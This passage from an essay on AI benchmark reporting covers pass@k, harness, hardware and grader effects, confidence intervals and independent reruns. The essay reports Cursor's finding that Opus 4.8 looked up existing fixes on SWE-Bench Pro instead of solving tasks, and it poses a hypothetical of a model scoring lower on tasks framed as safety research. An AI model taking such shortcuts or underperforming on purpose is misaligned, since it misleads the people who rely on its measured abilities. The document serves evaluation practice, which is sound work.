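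SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out a program's logic without its source code. OpenAI reported that Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, while Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. If all the tasks had been equally hard for Sol and its attempts independent, it would have solved about 96% within four. Sol must have failed repeatedly on many of the same tasks, so retrying would help a user much less than the single-attempt score suggests.

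A high pass@k is useful when successes are easy to check, for example by running a program's tests. Otherwise the user still has to find the right answer among the *k*. With majority voting, the tester grades only the most common of the *k* answers. If all the wrong answers were identical, voting among five of the ten attempts above would succeed only about 8% of the time, because three of the five would have to be right. If no two wrong answers matched, two right answers would be enough, and voting would succeed half the time.

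In best-of-*k*, a selector such as a scoring model picks one of *k* attempts to submit. With five of these attempts, a random selector would score 30% and a perfect one would score 92%. The score depends on both the model and the selector, so the tester has to describe both.

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* reports a result that used the benchmark's own scores to choose between two models' runs. Zeng, Wang and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 in a harness called Schema, which has the model write each game's rules as a program and test them. They then reran every game that scored below 80 with Fable 5 and kept the higher score. They disclosed this rule, and their result is evidence that a good harness helps a lot. But the 99% comes from two models with a second try at the low-scoring games, and in ordinary use nobody has a benchmark score for choosing between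 results.

Readers need to know how many runs produced a score, even when it is a plain pass@1. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* found that single-run scores on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was picked. ARC Prize uses a single run for each setting. Astra scored 39.0% on OpenAI's set of 20 software flaws. One attempt at each flaw with no partial credit could only produce a multiple of 5%, so OpenAI must have averaged several attempts or given partial credit. Its footnote on the test doesn't explain which.

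### Effort, time and token limits

The effort setting can decide which model leads a table. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, notes that Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis index at its "max" setting, but that the top models all tie at 62 points if Fable runs at the lower "xhigh" setting. He also finds that the best Claude and GPT-6.2 scores are similar on most of OpenAI's own charts, but that OpenAI's models reach any given score at a much lower price. A table of best scores alone would not show the difference in price.

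Limits on turns and time can lower a model's score when the model reaches them. Sol scored 5.5% on the 20 recent software flaws, against Astra's 39.0%. In a footnote, OpenAI calls Sol's score an artifact of the benchmark's 300-turn limit and adds that Sol reached 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. Astra's score is about seven times Sol's first score and a little over three times its second. But the 11.5% reflects a reasoning level that OpenAI doesn't sell, according to TNW.

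OpenAI removed ExploitGym's six-hour time limit when testing Astra and Sol. It says this had little effect because both models are fast, and this kind of explanation lets a reader disregard the change. Token limits, which cap how much text a model may process or write, should be reported with the same care. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 includes a correction to a token limit.

Testers should report both the official spending limit and what they spent. ARC Prize's policy limits each run on the semi-private games to $10,000, but all 12 Astra runs cost more than that, and the cheapest cost $17,332. ARC Prize published the cost of every run, so readers can see that the cap didn't apply.

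### Tools, harness and hardware

A coding test with open internet access may partly measure how well a model looks up answers. Cursor, a company that sells an AI coding tool, built an agent to read the records of test runs on SWE-Bench Pro and found that in 63% of the tasks Opus 4.8 solved, the model had retrieved the existing fix instead of working it out. When Cursor blocked access to the projects' histories and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

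Opus 4.8 could apparently solve most of the tasks on which it had looked up the fix without doing so. Those tasks accounted for about 55 points of its original score, but it lost only 14 points when it couldn't access the fixes. Cursor has a commercial interest in coding benchmarks, but self-interest probably doesn't explain the finding, because its own model lost more than its competitor's.

ARC Prize says it gives models no code execution or web search unless it declares them in the test configuration. It also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run its own programs. For one maze game with guards, Astra built a route finder, added combat rules and wrote a script to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no such tools.

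The prompt is part of the harness too. On FrontierCode, OpenAI instructed Astra to follow each project's conventions and avoid excessive test files and unnecessary complexity. The instructions resemble ones OpenAI uses in its coding product, and the company says it didn't optimize their wording for the test. But OpenAI didn't report a score without them, so readers can't tell how much they helped.

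Even the prompt's description of a task's purpose could affect the score. Suppose a model did worse on a set of coding tasks when the prompt presented them as safety research than when it presented them as ordinary engineering. A tester who published the tasks and the score but not the prompt would leave out the cause of the difference.

Hardware has a similar effect on agentic tests, because the model installs software and runs programs during the test. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) ran the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six hardware setups, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks each time. The strictest setup gave each task the processor power and memory that the benchmark recommends and stopped the task as soon as it used more. The loosest had no cap, and the model scored six points higher there than under the strictest.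 Chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time.

Two effects contributed to the rise. Up to about three times the recommended resources, crashes became rarer (from 5.8% of tasks to 2.1%), but the score didn't clearly improve, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the score rose by almost four points while crashes fell by only 1.6 points, so the extra resources were helping the model solve tasks. For example, one task requires fitting a statistical model. Some AI models begin by installing a large set of data science packages, which uses up the memory under tight limits before they start on the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need much less memory.

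The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each and found that five times as much memory raised the score by 1.54 points. The company replicated the main result on several of its own models but did not rigorously test other companies' models.

Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both the guaranteed resources and when the system stops a task. It also advises skepticism about leads under three points on agentic leaderboards unless the testers document and match their setups. This advice seems sensible for Terminal-Bench but may be too strict for benchmarks that use little memory. OpenAI's ARC-AGI-3 comparison shows that differences in the harness can produce much larger false leads.

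### Graders, exclusions and rivals' scores

When another model grades the answers, the report should name it, because a grader may favor answers written in the style of its own developer's models. OpenAI used its own GPT-5.4 to grade the Claude models on the medical benchmark HealthBench Professional, following the benchmark's intended procedure. It also adjusted the scores for length, so they are not comparable with unadjusted scores from someone else. Mowshowitz worries more broadly that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is his impression from using the model and reading other people's reports, not a test result.

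Testers can exclude crashed runs as well as refused questions. If 5.8% of tasks crash, as in Anthropic's strictest setup, and the model solves 60% of all tasks, dropping the crashed tasks raises the reported score to 63.7%. Keeping tasks that nobody can solve lowers the score. OpenAI warns that some of its 20 software flaws may not allow the attack that the test asks for, so even a perfect model might score below 100%. ARC Prize's policy is to say when it leaves out an effort setting and explain why, for example because the connection to the model kept failing.

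A developer that reports a rival's score needs to give all the same details, but it may not have them if it copied the score from someone else's publication. On BenchCAD, OpenAI listed Astra at 95.9% and Fable 5.1 at 84.3%, but the Fable 5.1 score comes from a version of the test with three modifications, which Anthropic describes in its system card. The gap may be real, but these two scores can't establish its size. When ARC Prize announced its own verified scores, it explained that self-reported and third-party results often differ in the choice of tasks, the prompts and many other factors.

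### NIST's draft practices and STREAM

Two published standards overlap with this list. In 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released draft practices for automated benchmark evaluations of language models. The practices are voluntary and cover how to choose a benchmark, run it, and analyze and report the results.

McCaslin, Alaga, Nedungadi and colleagues proposed STREAM in 2025 as a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, beginning with chemistry and biology. Under STREAM, a report should describe the test design, grading and model setup, compare the model's performance with that of humans, and explain how the results affected the developer's decisions.

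Human results would also help readers interpret ordinary capability scores, as they do on ARC-AGI-3. Linking a score to a decision matters less for ordinary capabilities, since a model's skill with spreadsheets, for example, is unlikely to require extra safeguards.

### A complete entry

The entry below includes every detail on the list, plus a human result and a standard error. The models, benchmark and numbers are invented.

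| Detail | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and safeguards | Model A, version of October 1, 2026, as sold through the API, with all safety filters on |
| Benchmark and tasks | DeskTasks 2.1, offline set, all 240 tasks |
| Score | 61.5% of tasks fully completed, with no partial credit (pass@1, average of five attempts per task, standard error 2.8 points) |
| Other metrics | pass@5 of 74.2%; no voting or selection among attempts |
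| Effort | "High", chosen before testing; 52.0% at "low" and 62.1% at "max" |
| Limits and cost | 200 steps, 60 minutes and 400,000 tokens per attempt; 31 of the 1,200 attempts reached a limit and counted as failures; average cost $1.90 per attempt |
| Harness and prompt | The benchmark's public harness, version 1.4, with its default prompt; private reasoning kept between steps and old messages summarized; 68.0% in the developer's own harness |
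| Tools | Screen, mouse and keyboard; no terminal or internet access |
| Hardware | Four processor cores and 8 GB of memory guaranteed; the system stops a task at 24 GB |
| Grader | A script that checks the final files; staff read 100 records and found two wrong passes and three wrong failures |
| Refusals and exclusions | 14 refusals counted as failures; no fallback model; nine crashed attempts rerun; no tasks excluded |
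| Human result | 78% of tasks completed by 40 office workers with the same time limit |
| Rivals | Model B, 58.3%, run by the same team with the same harness, limits and number of attempts, at its highest effort setting |

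## When is a difference between two scores more than chance?

In the invented entry above, Model A leads Model B by 3.2 points, and Model A's standard error is 2.8 points. The standard error is how much a measured score typically varies by chance, so a lead this small could easily disappear in a second test. Real release documents rarely give a standard error, but a reader who knows the score and the number of tasks can usually estimate one.

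### Two sources of chance

A benchmark contains only some of the tasks its makers could have chosen, and a model may be lucky or unlucky with the selection. The model's answers also vary between runs, because it picks each piece of text partly at random. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, combines the two sources in one formula:

variance of the score = (*V* + *W*) / *n*

Here *n* is the number of tasks, *V* is the variance in the model's chance of success from task to task, and *W* is the average variance between repeated answers to the same task. The standard error is the square root of the result. Adding tasks shrinks both parts, while repeating the same tasks shrinks only the part from *W*.

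If every answer is either right or wrong and the model tries each task once, *V* + *W* is simply *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's success rate. The formula becomes:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

A score of 90% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/198), or 2.1 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the margin of a 95% confidence interval, here about ±4 points. (A method for 95% intervals should capture the true value in 95% of repeated tests.) On 30 competition problems, a score of 90% has a margin of about ±11 points. Halving the margin requires four times as many questions.

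### Small benchmarks and scores near 100%

The formula fails when a model solves every problem. With 30 of 30 correct, *p*(1 − *p*) is zero, so the margin is also zero, even though 30 problems can't prove that the model never fails. With 27 of 30 correct, the formula gives an interval from 79.3% to 100.7%, which extends past the highest possible score.

The Wilson interval avoids both problems. It contains every success rate within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, where the standard error is calculated from that rate rather than from the observed score. For a perfect score on *n* problems, the lower end is *n*/(*n* + 1.96²). With 30 problems that is 30/33.84, so the interval runs from about 89% to 100%. A perfect score on 30 problems is therefore compatible with a model that fails one problem in nine on average.

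In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested how often 95% intervals contain a model's true success rate. They simulated 80,000 test results on sets of 3 to 100 questions, with true rates spread evenly between 0 and 100%. At 100 questions, the usual intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals did well, as did simple Bayesian intervals, which treat all success rates as equally likely at first and then update on the results. If a model answers 30 of 30 questions correctly, the Bayesian interval runs from 88.8% to 99.9%. Bootstrap intervals, which resample the observed results, did poorly.

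Bowyer and colleagues call the shortfall "fairly catastrophic". That seems too strong for 100 questions, though the shortfall gets worse on smaller sets. They accept that the usual formula works with thousands of questions, but hard, expert-written benchmarks tend to be small.

### Which questions does the interval describe?

Miller treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from an endless supply of similar ones, called a super-population. The confidence interval then describes how the model would do on new questions. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) argues that a score on a fixed, published benchmark, or a comparison of two models on it, is meant to measure performance on those particular questions. A repeat of the test would use the same questions, so the choice of questions isn't a source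 of chance.

A score's margin of error can differ greatly depending on whether the score describes performance on the benchmark's own tasks or on new tasks of the same kind. Suppose a model always solves half of a benchmark's 100 tasks and never solves the other half. It scores 50% on every run, so its score on this benchmark has no uncertainty. As an estimate of its performance on new tasks of the same kind, that score has a margin of about ±10 points.

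In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call the two targets benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. They tested their methods on 22 models' results on three benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond. According to NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, the usual formula gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but overly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the benchmark itself even when the evidence that they would differ on similar questions is weak.

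NIST leaves the choice of target to the evaluator. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) is closer to Miller and says the narrow reading "rarely aligns with the broader interpretation desired". Ye also accepts that questions about a model's reasoning in general usually call for the broader target. He and Miller disagree mainly about comparisons of two models on the same questions, because Miller treats the questions as a sample in that case too.

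For launch posts, Miller's reading seems the right one. OpenAI publishes a GPQA score as evidence of broader ability, since buyers don't care about those 198 questions in particular. But nobody drew the questions at random, so it's hard to say what population they represent. The wider interval allows for luck in the selection of similar questions, but it doesn't measure how closely those questions resemble a buyer's own work.

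### Comparing two models on the same tasks

Two models given the same tasks tend to fail the same ones, and a paired comparison takes this into account. Suppose that on 500 shared tasks, both models solve 370, neither solves 80, model A alone solves 30, and model B alone solves 20. A scores 80% and B scores 78%.

Subtracting B's result from A's on each task gives 1 on 30 tasks, −1 on 20 and 0 on the other 450. The average difference is 10/500, or 2 points. The average squared difference is 50/500, so the variance is 0.1 − 0.02² = 0.0996, and the standard error is √(0.0996/500), or 1.41 points. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is therefore 2 ± 2.8 points, which includes zero.

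A reader who has only the two percentages must treat the scores as independent and add their variances:

√(0.80 × 0.20/500 + 0.78 × 0.22/500) = 2.58 points

That gives 2 ± 5.0 points. The paired interval is just over half as wide because the models' results cancel out on the 450 tasks where they agree.

McNemar's test, another way to test the gap, uses only the 50 tasks on which the models' results differ. If the models were equally good, each of these tasks would be like a coin toss, and 50 tosses split at least as unevenly as 30 to 20 about 20% of the time. Model A would need to win at least 33 of the 50 for the difference to pass the usual 5% threshold.

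Under Ye's reading, even the paired interval can be too wide. If A solves its 30 tasks and B its 20 on every run, A's lead on this benchmark is certain, though it is still weak evidence that A would lead on another 500 tasks.

Outsiders often can't run a paired test, because it requires each model's result on every task. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, analyzed a table from Meta's Llama 3 report that gives nine models' scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 14,042 questions. The table has only total scores, so Chandrahas had to treat them as independent. Nine models also make 36 pairs, and if all nine were equally good, a 5% threshold would still produce about two false differences on average. After Chandrahas corrected for this, three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking (0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points) were not significant.

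Each of those three gaps would have been statistically significant by the usual formula, without the correction for multiple comparisons. Someone who had planned from the start to compare only one of those pairs of models wouldn't need the correction, and a paired test might have found the gaps significant even with it. The result is a reason to be careful about reading a whole table as a ranking, but it doesn't show that the neighboring models are equal.

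### Tasks that share a source

The usual formula assumes that each task adds new information. Ten questions about one passage add less than ten unrelated questions would, because a model that misunderstands the passage may get all ten wrong. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for the correlation between results within a group. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was 1.34 points, about three times the 0.44 points from the usual formula. On MGSM, which has 250 math problems, each in ten languages, the clustered standard error was nearly twice the one from the usual formula.

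For groups of equal size, a formula from survey research gives the effect. The variance grows by a factor of:

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *m* is the number of tasks per group and *ρ* (rho) measures how alike results within a group are, from 0 for no more alike than any other tasks to 1 for identical. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested such predictions on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school math problems made by changing the names and numbers in templates. With ten variants per template and a *ρ* of 0.74, the factor is 7.7, so 100 problems carry about as much information as 13 unrelated ones.

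Qiu then drew many sets of 100 problems and measured how much a small model's score varied. The standard deviation was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, the usual 95% interval, which doesn't account for the templates, contained the model's score on the full pool only 51% of the time.

Coding tasks from the same project are much less alike. Qiu found a typical *ρ* of 0.034 on SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from 12 projects. But the groups are large, so if each project contributed about 42 tasks, the variance would still grow by a factor of about 2.4, and the margin would be about one and a half times as wide for a reader who wants to know how the model would do on other projects.

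Clustered standard errors require a reasonable number of groups. When Qiu drew 40 coding tasks from a single project, resampling whole projects was useless because there was only one. Results from earlier models can help when there are too few groups. Qiu used ten earlier submissions to SWE-bench to predict the extra spread for a typical new submission to within 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two projects.

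### Repeated runs and their limit

Running every task *K* times and averaging the results replaces *W* with *W*/*K* but does not change *V*. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks, so *V* is 1/12 and *W* is 1/6. A second run cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and six runs cut it by five ninths. Even unlimited runs would cut it by only two thirds, which would narrow the confidence interval by about 42%.

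*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured a smaller gain from repeated runs. The study tested 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, with two prompts and five runs each. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, leaving little variation for repetition to remove. Unlimited runs would narrow the interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% for the model that gained most.

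The researchers used a fairly low temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. A higher temperature would probably increase the gain. Longer tasks might also increase it, since *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* found that single runs on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to six points.

Zhou and colleagues also found that counting five runs of 99 problems as 495 separate results produced an interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide as it should be for the fixed set. With correct intervals for new problems, the differences between 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs in their ranking could be due to chance.

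Anthropic's results on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad are an extreme case because the contest has only six problems. Anthropic ran Mythos 5 ten times on each problem at each of four effort settings, 240 attempts in all, and reported 99.8% at three of the settings. If the model solved all six problems every time and each problem counted as one result, the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate on new problems would run from 61% to 100%.

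Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make the model's answers vary less. Suppose a model's chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 1. At a temperature of zero, it will always answer a question correctly if its chance was above one half, and always incorrectly otherwise. *W*, the variance between runs on the same question, falls to zero, but *V*, the variance between questions, triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and more runs cannot reduce it.

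Repeating a test is still useful for measuring the two sources of chance separately, and Zhou and colleagues think two or three runs are enough. NIST gives an example from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Models averaged about 83% both on questions about simple tables and on questions about whether an argument is valid. On the table questions, their answers to each question varied less between runs, but their scores varied more between questions. Keller and colleagues separated these effects with a mixed model, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each AI model. This method can also give narrower intervals, but it requires more assumptions.

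### How many tasks a 3-point gap needs

A tester can calculate in advance how many tasks it takes to detect a gap. The usual aim is an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of size *δ* (delta) while wrongly declaring a difference between equal models only 5% of the time. The number of tasks is then:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *D* / *δ*²

where *D* is the variance of the difference between the two models on a single task. Miller works this out for a 3-point gap with *D* = 1/9 and gets 969 questions, and therefore advises that new benchmarks have at least 1,000.

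The example mistakenly gives the variance of the difference as 1/9. Miller assumes that each model's chance of success has a variance of 1/12 and that the two chances have a correlation of 0.5, so the variance of the difference is 1/12 + 1/12 − 1/12 = 1/12. This correction lowers the number of questions needed to about 727. The example also assumes that the tester knows each model's exact chance of success on every question. If each model instead gives one right-or-wrong answer per question, *D* rises to 5/12 and the number of questions needed rises to about 3,600. The recommended minimum of 1,000 questions is therefore, if anything, too low for single runs on questions like these.

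For right-or-wrong tasks, *D* is roughly the share of tasks on which the two models get different results, which makes the formula easy to use:

| Share of tasks on which the models differ | Tasks needed to detect a 3-point gap |
|---|---|
| 5% | about 440 |
| 10% | about 870 |
| 20% | about 1,740 |

GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, enough to detect a gap of roughly 4.5 points between two models whose results differ on 5% of them. All six models in OpenAI's launch table for Astra are within 3.4 points of each other. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in 12 languages, makes the same kind of calculation with a stricter 1% significance threshold. Each language has only about 26 test items, so detecting a difference between two systems whose results differ on a quarter of them would require a 34-point gap, and *PolyRoute* doesn't rank systems by language.

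Adding tasks doesn't reduce the variation that comes from the choice of prompt or grader model, which can shift all the results together. In simulations, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that the usual confidence intervals missed the true value more often as the number of tasks grew. This happens because the interval narrows with more tasks while the shift from the prompt and grader stays the same size.

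### The best of several noisy scores

The highest of several noisy scores is usually too high, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. Suppose ten models are equally good and their scores are independent, each with a standard error of 2 points. On average, the top score will be about 3 points above the models' true level, because it belongs to whichever model was luckiest.

Choosing the highest of several scores can also inflate the result for a single model. OpenAI reported each of Astra's scores as the maximum at any effort setting. If six settings were equally good and chance moved each result by about 1 point, the reported maximum would be about 1.3 points too high on average. A developer that picks which version to release by its benchmark scores introduces the same bias. Rerunning the winner and reporting only the new result would remove the bias from lucky answers, but removing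 the bias from tasks that happened to favor the winner would require new tasks.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the bias in the top score on the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, where 173 entries had attempted the same 500 tasks. They drew 268 tasks at random, with repeats allowed, found the leader on that draw, and measured how far its score there exceeded its score on all 500. They did this 5,000 times and scaled the average excess down to allow for the smaller number of tasks. The two tied leaders had scored 79.2%, and the estimated bias was 0.9 points, which lowers their corrected score to 78.3%.

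To check the method, the researchers picked the top-scoring model on half of a benchmark's tasks and scored it on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 points to 0.73. The bias from picking the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. Keeping a benchmark private doesn't reduce this bias, because the bias doesn't come from training on the questions.

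The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Such small gains cast doubt on the new records but don't show that they were false. Both the new and old records are inflated because each was the top score of its day, so some of the bias cancels when you subtract one from the other. Xu and colleagues could not reliably tell the top 13 entries apart, which is more useful to know.

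### What release documents report

OpenAI's launch table for Astra has no margins of error and doesn't give the number of tasks for OSWorld 2.0. If each task were scored as right or wrong, the test would need about 340 tasks for Astra's 6.9-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol to exceed the margin of error for the difference between two independent scores. Scores with partial credit usually vary less, so fewer tasks might be enough.

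Anthropic does somewhat better. Miller wrote the 2024 paper at Anthropic, and the company's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 follows some of its advice. According to Digital Applied (2026), scores in the card are averages over five trials unless otherwise noted. Anthropic gives intervals for DeepSearchQA, a search test with 900 prompts. Mythos 5 answered 87.0% ± 2.2% fully correctly and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, 86.9% ± 2.2%, so a reader can see that they tied. The usual formula gives the same 2.2 for 900 tasks. The card's curves for ProgramBench, a test of rebuilding programs, also have shaded 95% intervals.

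The card reports some other results less carefully. Its chart of Humanity's Last Exam scores at different effort settings uses a single run for each point. On ArxivMath, a set of 71 research-level problems, Mythos 5 scored 78.52% over four runs. That is 223 of 284 attempts, and one more success would have raised the score by 0.35 points, so the second decimal place is meaningless. Tables that others compile from the cards have no intervals either. R&D World (2026), for example, lists Mythos 5 at 95.5% and Fable 5 at 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified, although the two models share the same weights.

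The card also reports that Mythos 5 scored 28.6% on CritPt, a benchmark of 70 research-level physics challenges, "ahead of GPT-5.5 (27.1%)". The 1.5-point gap equals about one challenge. If the two scores came from independent single runs, the margin of error on the gap would be ±14.8 points. Pairing the results by challenge would narrow the margin, but it would still be larger than the gap. If the models differed on only seven challenges, with Mythos 5 solving four of them and GPT-5.5 the other three, the margin would be about ±7 points.

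Some of the CritPt scores must be averages over several runs, because Claude Opus 4.8's 20.9% isn't a whole number of challenges out of 70. Averaging reduces the margin of error, but Mythos 5's lead could be statistically significant only if the two models had almost the same success rate on every challenge, which is very unlikely for models from different companies. Mythos 5's higher score is therefore almost no evidence that it is better at physics.

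The table below applies the same rough test to other gaps between published scores. The number of tasks in DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, comes from Vellum, a software company. RiemannBench is a set of research-level mathematics problems. The margins are calculated as if the scores came from independent single runs, so they are wider than those from a paired test on averaged runs.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Higher score | Lower score | Gap | Margin |
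|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CritPt | 70 | 28.6% (Mythos 5) | 27.1% (GPT-5.5) | 1.5 | ±14.8 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 113 | 74.1% (GPT-6 Astra) | 72.7% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 1.4 | ±11.5 |
| ArxivMath | 71 | 78.5% (Mythos 5) | 71.5% (GPT-5.5) | 7.0 | ±14.2 |
| RiemannBench | 25 | 55.0% (Mythos 5) | 43.0% (Mythos Preview) | 12.0 | ±27.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 2,500 | 59.0% (Mythos 5) | 56.8% (Mythos Preview) | 2.2 | ±2.7 |
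| SWE-Bench Pro, public tasks | 731 | 80.3% (Mythos 5) | 69.2% (Opus 4.8) | 11.1 | ±4.4 |

Only the SWE-Bench Pro gap is clearly more than chance on this test. The gap on Humanity's Last Exam might also be more than chance on a paired test, where the margin of error would shrink to about ±1.9 points if the two models' results were correlated at 0.5. The 12-point gap on RiemannBench is weaker evidence despite its size, because the benchmark has only 25 problems.

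Anyone who has the results can easily publish intervals. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports that Fable 5 scored 65.5% ± 6.2% on the company's own coding benchmark, against 45.3% ± 6.3% for Opus 4.8. Even if we treat the scores as independent, they differ by 20 ± 9 points, so the lead is more than chance. The next four models scored between 40.8% and 45.3%, with margins of more than six points each, so their order could easily be chance.

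## Can outsiders reproduce the published scores?

A margin of error accounts for chance, but not for the possibility that the developer ran the test differently than described, that the model had seen the questions before, or that the developer would have withheld a worse score. Outsiders can check the first possibility by rerunning the test, if they have the model, the tasks and the settings. But a rerun can't reveal memorized answers, because a model that has memorized them will score just as well the second time. It also can't reveal how many other results the developer left out.

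### Independent reruns

On simple tests, outsiders get almost the same scores as developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of NIST, tests models for the US government. CAISI (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.6 for comparison when it evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, and Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* gives independent scores for GPT-6 Astra. The table compares these results with those OpenAI and Anthropic published.

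| Model and benchmark | Published by the developer | Independent result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPQA Diamond | 96.0% | 96.1% at "max" effort, 96.3% at "xhigh" (Artificial Analysis) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, GPQA Diamond | 91.3% | 91% (CAISI) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, SWE-bench Verified | 80.8% | 79% (CAISI) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, ARC-AGI-2 | 69.2% | 63% (CAISI) |

Each question on GPQA Diamond is worth half a point, so those gaps are tiny. CAISI notes that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompts, harness and token limits. The gap on ARC-AGI-2 is larger, at six points, but CAISI took a simple average over tasks, while ARC Prize, whose official score Anthropic quotes, combines the results differently.

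Epoch AI made the same comparison on GPQA Diamond for eight models released up to 2025, including GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick. No gap exceeded 2.8 points, none was statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. This is good evidence against large exaggerations, but the comparison could miss small ones. Epoch's standard errors of two to three points mostly reflect the choice of questions, and they overstate the uncertainty in the gaps because the developers used the same 198 questions. Seven of the companies had published their own scores, which were on average 1.1 points higher than Epoch's, with six of the seven higher. This may only mean that developers know their models' best settings.

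For many newer scores, no independent group has rerun the test. Morph, a vendor of coding tools, checked Scale AI's standardized SWE-Bench Pro leaderboard on September 14, 2026, and found no public-set entry for Fable 5, Opus 5, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The leaderboard therefore had no public-set score to compare with the 80.3% that Anthropic had published for Fable 5.

Outsiders often lack the means to rerun a test. Only two of the 13 companies in the transparency index had released the code and prompts for their evaluations. Tests can also be expensive to run. One task in the Artificial Analysis index costs $6.24 on average with OpenAI's Astra at its highest effort setting. Some tests need a version of the model that the public can't use. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI tested Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview with their outer safety filters switched off. GLM-5.2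 was easier to check because its developer, the Chinese company Z.ai, lets anyone download it. CAISI ran it on its own servers and reproduced Z.ai's scores on GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026.

### Innocent reasons for a gap

When a rerun gives a different score, the usual cause is a different setup. Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond with various prompts and temperatures and got average scores from 74% to 80%. With so few questions, that spread could be chance. According to The Decoder, three popular testing programs use different default temperatures (0, 0.5 and 1). Epoch AI says testers often leave such settings out of their reports, which makes the exact cause of a gap hard to find. On competition math, GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai supplies with the model. The prompt only asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence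 level.

The harness matters more on agentic tests. Anthropic measured GPT-5.2-Codex at 57.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the harness it used for Claude, and at 64.7% with OpenAI's own. Anthropic's summary table uses the higher figure, so GPT-5.2-Codex appears nearly tied with Opus 4.6 at 65.4%, although the two models were about eight points apart in the same harness. The Decoder reports that Epoch found switching the harness on SWE-bench Verified changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

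Testers may not use the same tasks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, but Epoch AI runs only the 484 that work reliably on its machines, CAISI runs 489, and OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5. Leaving out 16 tasks could change a score by at most 3.2 points, and Epoch expects the real effect to be far smaller. Repairing faulty tasks can have a larger effect. Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% on the airline section of τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents, and 87.8% after Anthropic corrected errors in the tasks and grading.

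The same answers can get different scores if the grading prompt changes. BrowseComp-Plus is a search test with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, which removes the differences between search engines. When Anthropic regraded GPT-5's existing answers with a new grading prompt, the score rose from 70.12% to 72.89%, because grading with the old prompt had marked some correct answers wrong.

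Sometimes the cause of a discrepancy stays unknown. Vals AI measured Opus 4.5 at 55.2% on its Finance Agent benchmark, while Anthropic got 61.07% with what it describes as the same settings. Anthropic published both figures without explaining the difference. In its next system card, it used only Vals AI's results, which were 60.7% for Opus 4.6 and 55.2% for Opus 4.5. If Anthropic had compared Vals AI's score for Opus 4.6 with its own score for Opus 4.5, the new model would have looked slightly worse.

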